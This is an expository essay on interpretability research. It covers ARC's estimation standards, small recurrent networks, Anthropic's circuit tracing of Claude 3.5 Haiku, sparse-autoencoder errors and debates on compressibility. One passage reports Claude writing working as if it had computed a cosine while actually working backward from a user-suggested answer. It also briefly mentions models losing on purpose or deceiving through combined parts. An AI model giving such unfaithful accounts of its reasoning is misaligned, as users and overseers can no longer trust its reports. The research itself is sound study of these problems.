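A mechanistic estimator may still run the network on some inputs, but it differs from a sampler in what it infers from the results. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a network that outputs 1 on a hundred inputs, when nothing known about its structure suggests an average other than 0. A sampler would estimate the average as about 1. A mechanistic estimator can adjust its estimate only for those hundred inputs, because nothing known about the network implies that it treats other inputs the same way. Applying the result to other inputs requires first finding out why the network outputs 1 on these.

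ARC mainly compares mechanistic estimation with sampling by their *mean squared error*, the average squared difference between the estimate and the true value, when both use the same amount of compute. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation that lets a mechanistic estimator do at least as well as sampling, and calls this the *matching sampling principle*.

One could cheat by writing an "explanation" that simply states the network's accuracy. To prevent this, ARC requires the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network, such as what its average output is when part of the input is fixed, because a short explanation cannot list all the answers.

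### Counting surprises

ARC's other measure, *surprise accounting*, sets a standard for full understanding. It counts surprise in bits. An event with a probability of one half is worth 1 bit, one with a probability of a quarter is worth 2 bits, and so on. The total is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first part counts the things that have to turn out right for the explanation to work, and the second measures how unlikely the network's behaviour still seems to someone who knows the explanation.

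ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates that has eight true-or-false inputs and outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, each output is equally likely to be true or false, so the surprise is 256 bits. Someone might notice that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs. Stating this takes 1 bit and reduces the surprise to 256 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 106 bits, so the total is about 107 bits.

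The full explanation is that one half of the circuit is the opposite of the other, so one of them is always true. Showing this requires checking 15 places where the NOT gates match up, 7 pairs of AND and OR gates, and the last gate. The explanation takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

By this measure, a person fully understands a network if the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training used to find the network. A lookup table can therefore be a good explanation if the network has only memorised its answers and no other explanation leaves less surprise. Wilkenfeld defines understanding as compression and does not make an exception for this case.

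### The network with ten weights

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of small trained networks for testing these standards. The networks that ARC has studied most find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are *recurrent*, which means that they read one number at a time and feed their activations back in at each step:

new activations = ReLU(recurrent weights × old activations + input weights × next number)

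logits = output weights × final activations

The smallest network has two neurons and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it only has to find the smaller of the two. It has two input weights, four recurrent weights and four output weights, and gets about one in 13,000 inputs wrong.

Rescaling the neurons turns the input weights into 1 and −1 without changing what the network does. After the first number, neuron 1 is ReLU(x₀) and neuron 2 is ReLU(−x₀), so at most one of them is active. After the second number they are

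neuron 1 = ReLU(x₁ − p × old neuron 1 + q × old neuron 2)

neuron 2 = ReLU(−x₁ + r × old neuron 1 − s × old neuron 2)

In the trained network, p and s lie between 0 and 1, while q and r are at least 1. Let D be the logit for the second position minus the logit for the first. The signs of the output weights imply that

D = β × neuron 2 − α × neuron 1

where α and β are positive. The network is right if D is positive when x₁ is the smaller number and negative when x₀ is.

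ReLU divides the possible inputs into six regions, and within each of them D is a simple weighted difference:

| x₀ | x₁ | Active neurons | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Below px₀ | 2 | β(rx₀ − x₁) |
| Positive | Between px₀ and rx₀ | Both | (αp + βr)x₀ − (α + β)x₁ |
| Positive | Above rx₀ | 1 | α(px₀ − x₁) |
| Negative | Above sx₀ | 1 | α(qx₀ − x₁) |
| Negative | Between qx₀ and sx₀ | Both | (αq + βs)x₀ − (α + β)x₁ |
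| Negative | Below qx₀ | 2 | β(sx₀ − x₁) |

The network is always right in the four regions where only one neuron is active. In the first row, for example, x₁ is smaller than px₀. Since p is at most 1 and r is at least 1, x₁ is also smaller than both x₀ and rx₀. D is therefore positive, which is correct.

The two regions where both neurons are active contain the pairs in which the numbers are nearly equal. The network is always right in these regions only if x₀ and x₁ have exactly the same coefficient. In the trained network, the coefficients agree to about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹). If the coefficient of x₀ is larger, the network will be wrong about a pair such as x₀ = 1 and x₁ = 1.0002.

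The size of this defect gives the error rate. On a graph of x₀ against x₁, the network should switch its answer along the diagonal, but it switches along a line that is off by an angle of about 1/2¹² radians. This happens once in each of the two regions, so the inputs it gets wrong cover an angle of 1/2¹¹. With normally distributed inputs, every direction on the graph is equally likely, and a full turn is 2π. The error rate is therefore

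1 / (2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1 in 13,000

which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to give a comparable estimate.

ARC counts the surprise in this explanation as follows:

- The signs of the ten weights, and whether each recurrent weight is larger or smaller than 1 in size: 14 bits.
- Which of the two coefficients is larger in each region with one active neuron: 4 bits.
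- The agreement to 1 part in 2¹¹ in each of the two other regions: 2 × 11 = 22 bits.

The total is about 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains, since the calculation gives the error rate directly. A count of 36 bits might be fairer, because the coefficient ratios in the four regions with one active neuron in the table above are r, p, q and s, which the first item already covers.

ARC thinks that 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of selection in training, because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. ARC did not measure this, and it is the weakest step in the claim of full understanding. The claim is still convincing for this network, because the analysis covers every input and shows how to remove the defect. The answers are always right if p, q, r and s are all exactly 1 and the output weights are 1 and −1, because the two neurons then compute ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and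 ReLU(x₀ − x₁), as in the network that computes a distance.

### From 32 weights to 432

Checking the regions one by one works only for a small number of steps. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the surprise of such an explanation would soon exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights.

The next network has four neurons and 32 weights, takes three numbers as input, and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC found approximate symmetries that let it treat many regions together. The resulting estimates were roughly as accurate as sampling with the same amount of compute. ARC believes it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, but is less sure than it is for the smallest one. The analysis also let researchers build a version by hand that is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

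The third network has 16 neurons and 432 weights. It reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. Here ARC looked for neurons with recognisable jobs. Neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other neurons, and after rescaling they follow these rules closely:

new neuron 2 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)

new neuron 4 = ReLU(next number − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

If the list begins 3, 7, 5, they take these values:

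| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Neuron 2 holds the previous maximum, and neuron 4 holds how far the latest number exceeds it. Their sum is the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative.

Three more neurons build on this pair. Neuron 7 is the maximum so far minus the latest number. Neuron 6 is the same except that it leaves out the number before the latest, and neuron 1 instead leaves out the one before that. After 3, 7, 5, neurons 7, 6 and 1 have the values 2, 0 and 2. Only leaving out the 7 changes the result, which shows that 7 is the largest number. The second largest is then the maximum of the remaining numbers. Researchers used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time.

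This explanation covers only part of the trained network. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC could not match them to neurons in the hand-built network. The rules for the five known neurons are also approximate, and the errors grow for the more complicated ones. ARC has no estimate of the network's accuracy that competes with sampling, so by its own standards it does not understand the network. Someone who saw only the five neurons and the hand-built version might easily have thought that ARC did understand it.

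### Whether anyone has met the challenge

ARC challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that matches sampling on the 432-weight network, and said it would consider this a major breakthrough. The method also has to work when someone adds noise to the weights, because an estimate for a single network could be right by chance.

The challenge still appears to be open. Later in 2026, Paul Christiano announced in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that he was returning as executive director, and he wrote in the comments that explaining the AlgZoo networks "would be a huge milestone for us".

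One reader replied claiming to have done it. The reader's software gave an accuracy of 0.953019 for the 432-weight network, exactly matching a figure from sampling. The code was private, so others could not check it. The exact match is also a reason for doubt, because even with a million samples the sampled figure would typically be off by about 0.0002, and an independent calculation would rarely agree with it to six decimal places. The software may have sorted the errors in a sample into types rather than deduced how often they occur.

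ARC has made more progress with untrained networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes a method that passes a few statistics from layer to layer, such as the average of each activation and how strongly activations vary together. Over a wide range of computing budgets, the method was more accurate than sampling for networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and random weights. In some cases it reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the operations, although the code often took longer to run because nobody had optimised it.

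*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies random networks, which have no learned mechanism to discover, so its results do not yet show that the approach can explain anything training produces. The method assumes that the distribution of activations stays close to a bell curve, and training can make particular departures from that curve important. ARC hopes to track these departures as they arise. The paper conjectures that a mechanistic method can match any other kind of estimate if it has access to the record of training.

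ARC has also set up a contest for better methods with the competition platform AIcrowd. The contest covers only random networks, and its organisers call methods for trained networks "remarkably hard". According to ARC's announcement, the current methods break down as networks get deeper.

### Rare failures and unclear goals

Both measures usually depend on how well an explanation accounts for average accuracy. Like the earlier account that was right on 95 per cent of inputs, an explanation could score well and still leave out the inputs where a mistake is dangerous.

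This objection applies more to the choice of score than to the methods. Gross and colleagues' proofs can use any exactly definable score. ARC is especially interested in failures too rare for sampling to find, the subject of Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025). *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once. If the conditions are independent and each has a one-in-a-million probability, the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one such case, but about 3 million runs are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately.

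The example also shows how an estimate can go wrong where a proof would not. If the three conditions have a common cause and always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A proof would have to establish independence rather than assume it. ARC proposes searching thoroughly for hidden connections before trusting an estimate. That is reasonable for accidental patterns, but it is harder to know when to stop searching if someone might have deliberately put a failure in the network.

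An exact score also requires exact definitions of the task and its inputs. These are easy to give for finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has comparable definitions of a helpful answer or of the texts people will send to a language model. Until someone finds a substitute for such definitions, the strictest measures apply mainly to networks whose task people could have programmed themselves.

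### Explanations that nobody can follow

ARC accepts that an estimate could pass its tests without any person understanding the network. *Competing with sampling* says that the explanation of a large network may be as big as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would read it and produce the estimates. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

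According to Christiano, a good explanation of a chess program should predict how often the program wins from a given position, with less computation than playing the games. It should also help find positions where the program plays badly, and show when the program is likely to lose on purpose. But it would not enable anyone to explain the rules of chess.

This could count as understanding under Sharkey and colleagues' definition, because it uses knowledge of the mechanisms to predict and control behaviour. It would not count under de Regt's, because nobody could recognise the consequences without doing the calculation. It would still be more than the sealed program that always predicts correctly, because its predictions would depend on the network's parts, and someone could use them to find which parts cause a failure.

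The measures also leave out some things that people would call understanding. Anyone can see from a short table how neurons 2 and 4 keep track of the largest number, and can predict what the neurons will do with a new list. ARC's main measure doesn't count this discovery until someone uses it to improve an estimate of the whole network's accuracy.

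## What stays unexplained in large language models

Explanations have passed the strictest tests only for very small networks. For large language models, researchers have a more modest method called *circuit tracing*, which Anthropic published in March 2025. They use it to try to explain why a model produced one particular token after one prompt. Anthropic also published figures for how much the method misses.

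### How circuit tracing works

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network but does not show how the network computes them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, instead use a *transcoder*, which learns to do the work of the MLP layers with features that are easier to read. They proceed in five steps:

1. *Build a substitute.* They train a large set of features to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers, with a penalty for using many features at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output there and at every later layer. Their largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, has 30 million features. About 235 of them are active on an average token.
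2. *Fit it to one prompt.* They run the original model on a prompt and record how far the substitute's outputs are from the real ones. They add these differences back in as fixed *error terms*. They also freeze each head's attention pattern (the proportions in which it reads from earlier tokens) at its values in the original run.
3. *Draw the graph.* Each feature's input is now a plain sum of contributions from the prompt's tokens, earlier features and error terms. Every contribution becomes an arrow in an *attribution graph*.
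4. *Simplify the graph.* Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A program keeps the most influential features and connections, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
5. *Test it.* They strengthen or suppress features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

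The strength of an arrow is the activation of the feature it starts from, multiplied by the weight of the connection. Suppose a feature receives input from one feature with activation 2 and weight 3, and from another with activation 1 and weight 0.5, while an error term adds 1.5. Its total input is 6 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 8. Researchers can trace the 6 and the 0.5 further back, but not the 1.5, because no arrows lead into the error term.

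The error terms make the fitted substitute's output match the model's exactly, so the match is not evidence for the explanation. Without error terms or frozen attention, the largest substitute for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on only 50 per cent of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, because it left out tokens that the model had predicted with at least 80 per cent confidence.

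### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test case because the researchers could check each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", they found two main paths:

- *The size of the sum.* Features for the approximate size of each number feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. That feature feeds one for "the sum is near 92".
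- *The last digit.* Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a feature for adding such a pair, which the researchers write as "_6 + _9". It feeds one for "the sum ends in 5".

The two results together give 95, because the next closest numbers ending in 5 are 85 and 105, which are much further from 92.

The "_6 + _9" feature works like one entry in a memorised addition table. The model needs such a step because a feature's input is one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. Therefore

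input for 1 + 4, plus input for 2 + 3 = input for 1 + 3, plus input for 2 + 4

If a feature's inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 are both positive, its input for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 must be positive too. The feature will then also be active for a sum that isn't 5, so it cannot detect "the sum is 5" in a single step.

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model output 98, as if the last digit came from 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model output 91. The graph correctly showed which part of the answer would change but was not precise enough to always predict the new digit.

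Other researchers have found waves in how language models do addition. Ameisen and colleagues think that their features may be another view of these waves, and accept that the features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

### The model's own account

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the same sum and then asked how it had found the answer. Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. The researchers also traced how it computed the sum in this conversation and found the same two paths.

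In the addition method taught in school, the tens digit depends on whether the last digits add up to ten or more. Suppressing the model's features for the last digits left its estimate of the sum's size mostly intact. This is good evidence that the estimate does not come from carrying a one, although the error terms could hide further steps.

The model's explanation of addition doesn't match its computation because nothing in training required it to. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, most of which presumably describe the school method, whereas it learned to add because training rewarded correct answers.

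The same researchers found a more worrying mismatch when they asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and told it that someone had worked out the answer as 4. Claude wrote its reply as if it had calculated the cosine, but the graph showed it dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8. When they suggested other answers, Claude's written working consistently ended at those instead. These are a few chosen examples from a 2024 model, so they show that such accounts can be wrong but not how often.

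### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this share is hard to quantify and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One reason is the size of the error terms. The largest substitutes had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Error terms can account for a larger share of the influence on an answer. In one example graph from the 18-layer model, 39 per cent of the influence came from error terms and 61 per cent from the words of the prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, lists the 61 per cent as a result for the method, but Ameisen and colleagues report it for a single graph. Another prompt asked for malware in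 scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not trace why Claude refused.

The graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they don't explain why each head attends where it does. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" raises the logit of "Sally", but not that an induction head found it. In this case, the newer method reveals less than older ones. When Claude was asked to choose the year World War II ended from three options, the graph showed the letter B being copied from the correct option, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases where the important computation happens in attention.

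The graphs also normally show only active features, although a feature can matter because something has switched it off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar people suppress them. A graph of a correct answer about Michael Jordan therefore doesn't show them. The researchers found them by comparing Jordan with an invented person, Michael Batkin.

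In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) measured a related problem in small Pythia models. Many autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features and set the rest to zero. Suppose an autoencoder keeps two features, and three have scores of 5, 3 and 2.9. If an intervention lowers the 3 to 2.8, that feature drops to zero and the third jumps from zero to 2.9. A standard attribution graph predicts only the small fall from 3 to 2.8.

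Zeroing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74 to 89 per cent of Li's cases. On one pair of layers, the standard graph's typical error was 74 per cent of the true change. Reselecting the active features after the intervention reduced this to 12 per cent. Although the corrected graph described the autoencoder more accurately, it was worse at predicting how the intervention changed the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. When Li converted the predicted features back into activations, the resulting change was larger than the one that had occurred in the model.

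A graph for one prompt also does not show a general mechanism. Researchers can calculate weights between features that are the same for every prompt, but many of these weights are *interference*, meaning that they connect features that are never active together and so have no effect. In the 18-layer model, a significant proportion of the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Ameisen and colleagues got a readable general map of two-digit addition by including only features that are active on such sums. For ordinary language, it is harder to tell which features belong to the task. The same researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

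Finally, the substitute may reach the same result by different steps. The researchers made the same changes to the fitted substitute and the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Graphs were better at identifying which features matter. Across 20 prompts, the graphs' estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature.

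### What sparse autoencoders fail to capture

Sparse autoencoders leave a similar remainder, the error in the rebuilt activations, which some researchers call "dark matter".

Sparse autoencoders reconstruct a model's activations with some error. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict this error in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 using a linear function of the original activation, which would fail if the error were pure noise. The function accounted for 15 to 72 per cent of the variation in the error, depending on the autoencoder, and 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in the error's size. Larger autoencoders also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

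The predictable part shrinks as the dictionary grows, so it probably contains features the autoencoder has not learned yet. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stays about the same size as the dictionary grows. When new autoencoders were trained on each part separately, the one trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed its data less accurately and found features that were harder to interpret.

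*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* quotes the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted for one layer of the larger Gemma model:

unexplained share of variation ≈ 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of features)^(−0.317)

This gives about 31 per cent with 16,384 features and 22 per cent with a million. If the curve holds beyond the autoencoders anyone measured, no number of features would bring it below 18.6 per cent, though a different method might.

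A high score for explained variation can also hide a large error. In the middle layers of many language models, a few very large activations cause most of the variation to lie along one direction. In GPT-2, this direction accounts for 97 per cent of the variation. If an autoencoder reconstructs that direction almost perfectly but misses 14 per cent of the remaining variation, its total error is 0.14 × 0.03 ≈ 0.4 per cent, so it scores 99.6 per cent. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports an extreme case in Qwen-2.5-7B, where autoencoders explained 99.96 per cent of the variation but missed 33 per cent of the variation outside the main direction.

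Even a corrected score does not show how much the missing part matters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split the activation vectors for concepts into two parts. The smaller part, typically 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, consisted of directions that strongly affect which words the model produces. When they swapped this part for another concept's, that concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the larger part. An autoencoder could therefore rebuild most of an activation but miss the part that most affects the answer.

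A more direct test is to put the rebuilt activations into the model and measure its loss. Engels and colleagues found that the predictable and unpredictable errors both raise the loss roughly in proportion to their size. Published figures for this increase are hard to compare because they use different baselines. Suppose a model's normal loss is 3, and rebuilt activations raise it to 3.2. If setting the activations to zero gives a loss of 10, the autoencoder has preserved (10 − 3.2)/(10 − 3) ≈ 97 per cent of the performance. If researchers instead set the activations to their average and get a loss of 5, the same autoencoder has preserved only 90 per cent.

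### Progress by late 2026

Much of the recent work concerns attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns by how features interact and adds this information to attribution graphs. In 2026 Neuronpedia launched a public tool for making graphs that include attention. The Transformer Circuits Thread describes another tool, HeadVis, for studying single attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 3. According to the Thread, heads are harder to display than neurons, partly because they work across the whole text.

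In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that researchers still lacked tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token. They propose a way to find the parts of queries and keys that produce high attention when they match. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead describes training GPT-2 further so that each head attends to fewer tokens. The resulting circuits are much simpler, but they belong to the altered model and may not explain the original.

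Autoencoders have improved too. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* handles the dominant direction separately, which reduced the damage to a model's predictions by up to 44 per cent. This also cut the remaining reconstruction error by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5 per cent in the other models tested.

Language models can now do some of the manual work. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses them to label and group features, though this was tested on only one model and 15 reference graphs. The amount of material is still a problem on newer models. In June 2026 the Transformer Circuits Thread reported that even short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or word choice. Several workarounds had mixed success, including Anthropic's use of contrasting prompts to find the relevant features in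 Claude Opus 4.6.

Some researchers divide a model's weights, rather than its activations, into parts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that Bushnaq and colleagues did this for a language model with about 67 million weights. A part can span several attention heads. The number of parts in use stayed at roughly 6,500 to 7,000 however many the researchers allowed, whereas the number of transcoder features in use grew with the size of the dictionary. This suggests that the parts depend less on the researchers' choices than transcoder features do, but the model is tiny by current standards.

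### Different kinds of remainder

"Unexplained" can describe three situations, which call for different work:

- *Nobody has a label for the part.* This includes error terms and features whose examples have no clear pattern. Larger dictionaries should help with some of it, since the predictable part of the error shrinks as they grow.
- *The part has a good label, but nobody knows how the network computes it.* In the question about World War II, Ameisen and colleagues found features that are active on the correct option and showed that the answer depends on them. They do not know how the model works out which option is correct. More labels would not answer that, because someone has to trace what activates these features.
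- *The computation is spread too widely for any label.* A behaviour could come from thousands of small contributions, none of which means anything to a person, like the chess program that tended to bring its queen out early without having a rule for it.

It is difficult to prove that a computation belongs in the last group. Engels and colleagues' curve would have a floor if some information has no sparse description, but the floor could also reflect the limits of one type of autoencoder. Bushnaq and colleagues found another hint. For each input, their method marks most parts of the network as unimportant, and removing any combination of these should make little difference, but a deliberate search found combinations whose removal changed the output drastically. Either many small contributions matter together, or the method divided the network in the wrong places.

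### The case for partial maps

Defenders of circuit tracing argue that an incomplete map can still lead to correct predictions. Their best example starts with the "_6 + _9" feature from the sum of 36 and 59. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that it was also active in lists of academic references, just before the year of publication. One reference cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, and adding 36 to the year before, 1959, gives 1995, the year the model predicted.

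If the feature adds the last digits, replacing it with the feature for "_9 + _9" should make the year end in 8. When the researchers did this, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The test is convincing because a label based on simple sums correctly predicted a specific digit in a very different kind of text. It worked even though the researchers do not know how the model recognises that a reference calls for addition.

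Not all successful interventions are equally strong evidence. Some effects on later features follow automatically from how the researchers carry out the intervention, so those checks could not have failed. The researchers also often had to push features well beyond their normal values to change an answer, and they usually chose the layer where the effect was largest. They consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* independently found that the method can discover real structure, but also found hints that the substitute may divide a mechanism differently from the original model.

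Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, without claiming that the cases are typical. They chose these cases because the method had worked on them. An investigator who has to explain a particular answer, such as a dangerous one, cannot choose the prompt that way. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that such an investigator would get a satisfying graph about one time in four.

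## Whether a large network can be understood, and whether it needs to be

Better tools may let researchers trace a larger share of a model's answers. Some researchers still expect the effort to fail, because a large network contains more detail than anyone could grasp. A separate dispute is whether people need to understand a whole network to use it safely.

### The argument from compression

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) make an early version of the pessimistic argument. People understand the program that defines and trains an image-recognition network. It can be less than 100 lines long, and students who learn how it works can adapt it to new problems. But the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain how it distinguishes a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic. Lillicrap and Kording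 conclude that, at least so far, meaningful understanding requires a compact description.

They then use two games to ask whether a trained network has one. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player needs only three rules to be unbeatable. Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for Go. People have written many books of advice, but any small number of rules leaves out a lot of information about how to play better. A rough count of plausible games, with 800 moves and 100 choices for each, gives 100⁸⁰⁰ = 10¹⁶⁰⁰, and a rule that excludes half of them still leaves 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹.

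Everyday knowledge is just as hard to compress. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people can recognise about 30,000 categories of object. People also know many unrelated facts about each category. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and they are red in a famous song. No formula produces these facts, so a network can only reproduce them by storing them. Lillicrap and Kording also report that engineers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers.

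A network as capable as a person would therefore have no description that is both compact and good enough to do the network's job. Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying its architecture, its training objective and the rule for adjusting its weights instead, because these can be described compactly. They allow that someone may yet find a way to understand trained networks, or prove it impossible.

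Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, apply similar reasoning to language models. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which is a billion times smaller. They argue that if a text that short could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model.

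They add that compression loses the rare cases. Much of a model's complexity handles situations where no simple rule gives the right answer, and these are often the dangerous ones. The account that was right on 95 per cent of the small network's inputs had this fault, since leaving out neuron C was part of what made it short.

### Facts and the machinery that uses them

Facts about balloons have no short summary, but the mechanism for using them may still be simple. Anyone can understand a telephone directory without memorising it, because the names are in alphabetical order and each has a number beside it. A language model may likewise hold millions of facts and retrieve them in only a few ways. Induction heads show that some machinery doesn't depend on particular facts, since they can continue a repeated sequence of random tokens. ARC's surprise accounting also allows a lookup table to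 serve as the explanation of memorised facts if there is no better one.

Go is a harder case because a strong player's knowledge of exceptions is part of the player's judgement, and it may not separate into a small mechanism and a large table. Yet a researcher at ARC points out that AlphaZero, which plays both Go and chess, has a very short description. The rules of the game, the learning algorithm and a random seed (a number that fixes all the random choices) are in principle enough to reproduce every weight.

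A Go network such as AlphaZero is compressible in one sense, because the short program that trained it is enough to reproduce its weights. But using that description means repeating the whole training, which gives the same weights as before and doesn't explain why AlphaZero prefers one move to another. People want a description that is short and also gives answers quickly. The ARC researcher suggests that a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run, might capture the structure of such a network. For a language model, even the shortest program would need the training text as well.

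Some detail also doesn't matter. A string of random digits has no shorter description, yet "it's random" covers everything important about it. A network's stored facts about balloons are more useful than random digits, but someone who wants to know how the network retrieves facts can ignore most of them. The compression argument is therefore strong against the hope of replacing the network with a short text, but weaker against the hope of explaining how it works without restating the facts it stores.

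### One piece at a time

In *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, a short reply to Lillicrap and Kording, Ierusalem and Senin (2019) deny that compactness is what makes the training code understandable. They imagine a network with 1,000 weights and 10,000 lines of code. They argue that people would still understand the code better than the network, because people can work out how a mistake in one line affects everything else but often can't do this for a mistake in the network's architecture.

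Large programs support this reply. No single person knows every line of a modern operating system, but programmers can study one part and rely on short descriptions of what the others do. Similarly, an explanation of a language model could be too long for anyone to read in full, and people could read only the part they need. Comparing a terabyte with a paragraph assumes that one person has to hold the whole explanation in mind at once.

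Networks may not divide up so neatly. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argues for trying to understand networks fully. One reader objected that nobody can be certain of an answer about one part without knowing all the rest, because hidden structure elsewhere could invalidate it. The worry is realistic, since in self-repair later components can change the effect of removing an earlier one. The ARC researcher similarly argues that a single neuron is too simple to deceive anyone, but the neurons together might be able to, so dividing a network into simple parts is reassuring only if the parts cannot combine to do harm.

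Programmers avoid this problem by limiting how the parts of a program affect each other, and training can do something similar. Gao compares this approach with a 2022 explanation of how a language model picks the right name in sentences like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango. That explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and did not cover the MLP layers. Gao's team trained new models to have sparse circuits and can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

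The result shows that the length of an explanation depends on the network's training as well as on the task. It doesn't show that ordinary models contain such small circuits. Gao expects that the technique could extend to existing models, but says that randomly chosen neurons in the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits. The next goal is a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model.

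Some networks may also be impossible to understand, however long anyone studies them. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power could learn more from its code than from its outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless. Ordinary training isn't designed to do this, so the result is a warning about the worst case. The ARC researcher takes it as a reason to watch networks during training and record each structure as it forms.

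### What a theory of training could explain

Lillicrap and Kording also recommended looking at training, though for them it was a substitute for understanding the weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes a growing body of mathematical work on training, and proposes to call it *learning mechanics*. One of its simpler results concerns two settings that engineers have to choose. The *batch size* is the number of examples the network sees before each change to its weights, and the *learning rate* controls how large the change is. For the simplest training method, doubling both and halving the number of steps often leaves the course of training almost unchanged:

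| | Batch size | Learning rate | Steps | Examples seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 256 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 2.56 million |
| Equivalent settings | 512 | 0.2 | 5,000 | 2.56 million |

Theorists can derive this rule by treating training as smooth motion with random noise. Other work shows how to find good settings on a narrow network and use them on a much wider one. This goes some way towards meeting a standard that Ierusalem and Senin set. They think people understand neural networks only if, when told that the best model for a task has 100 layers, they can say that 101 would be better.

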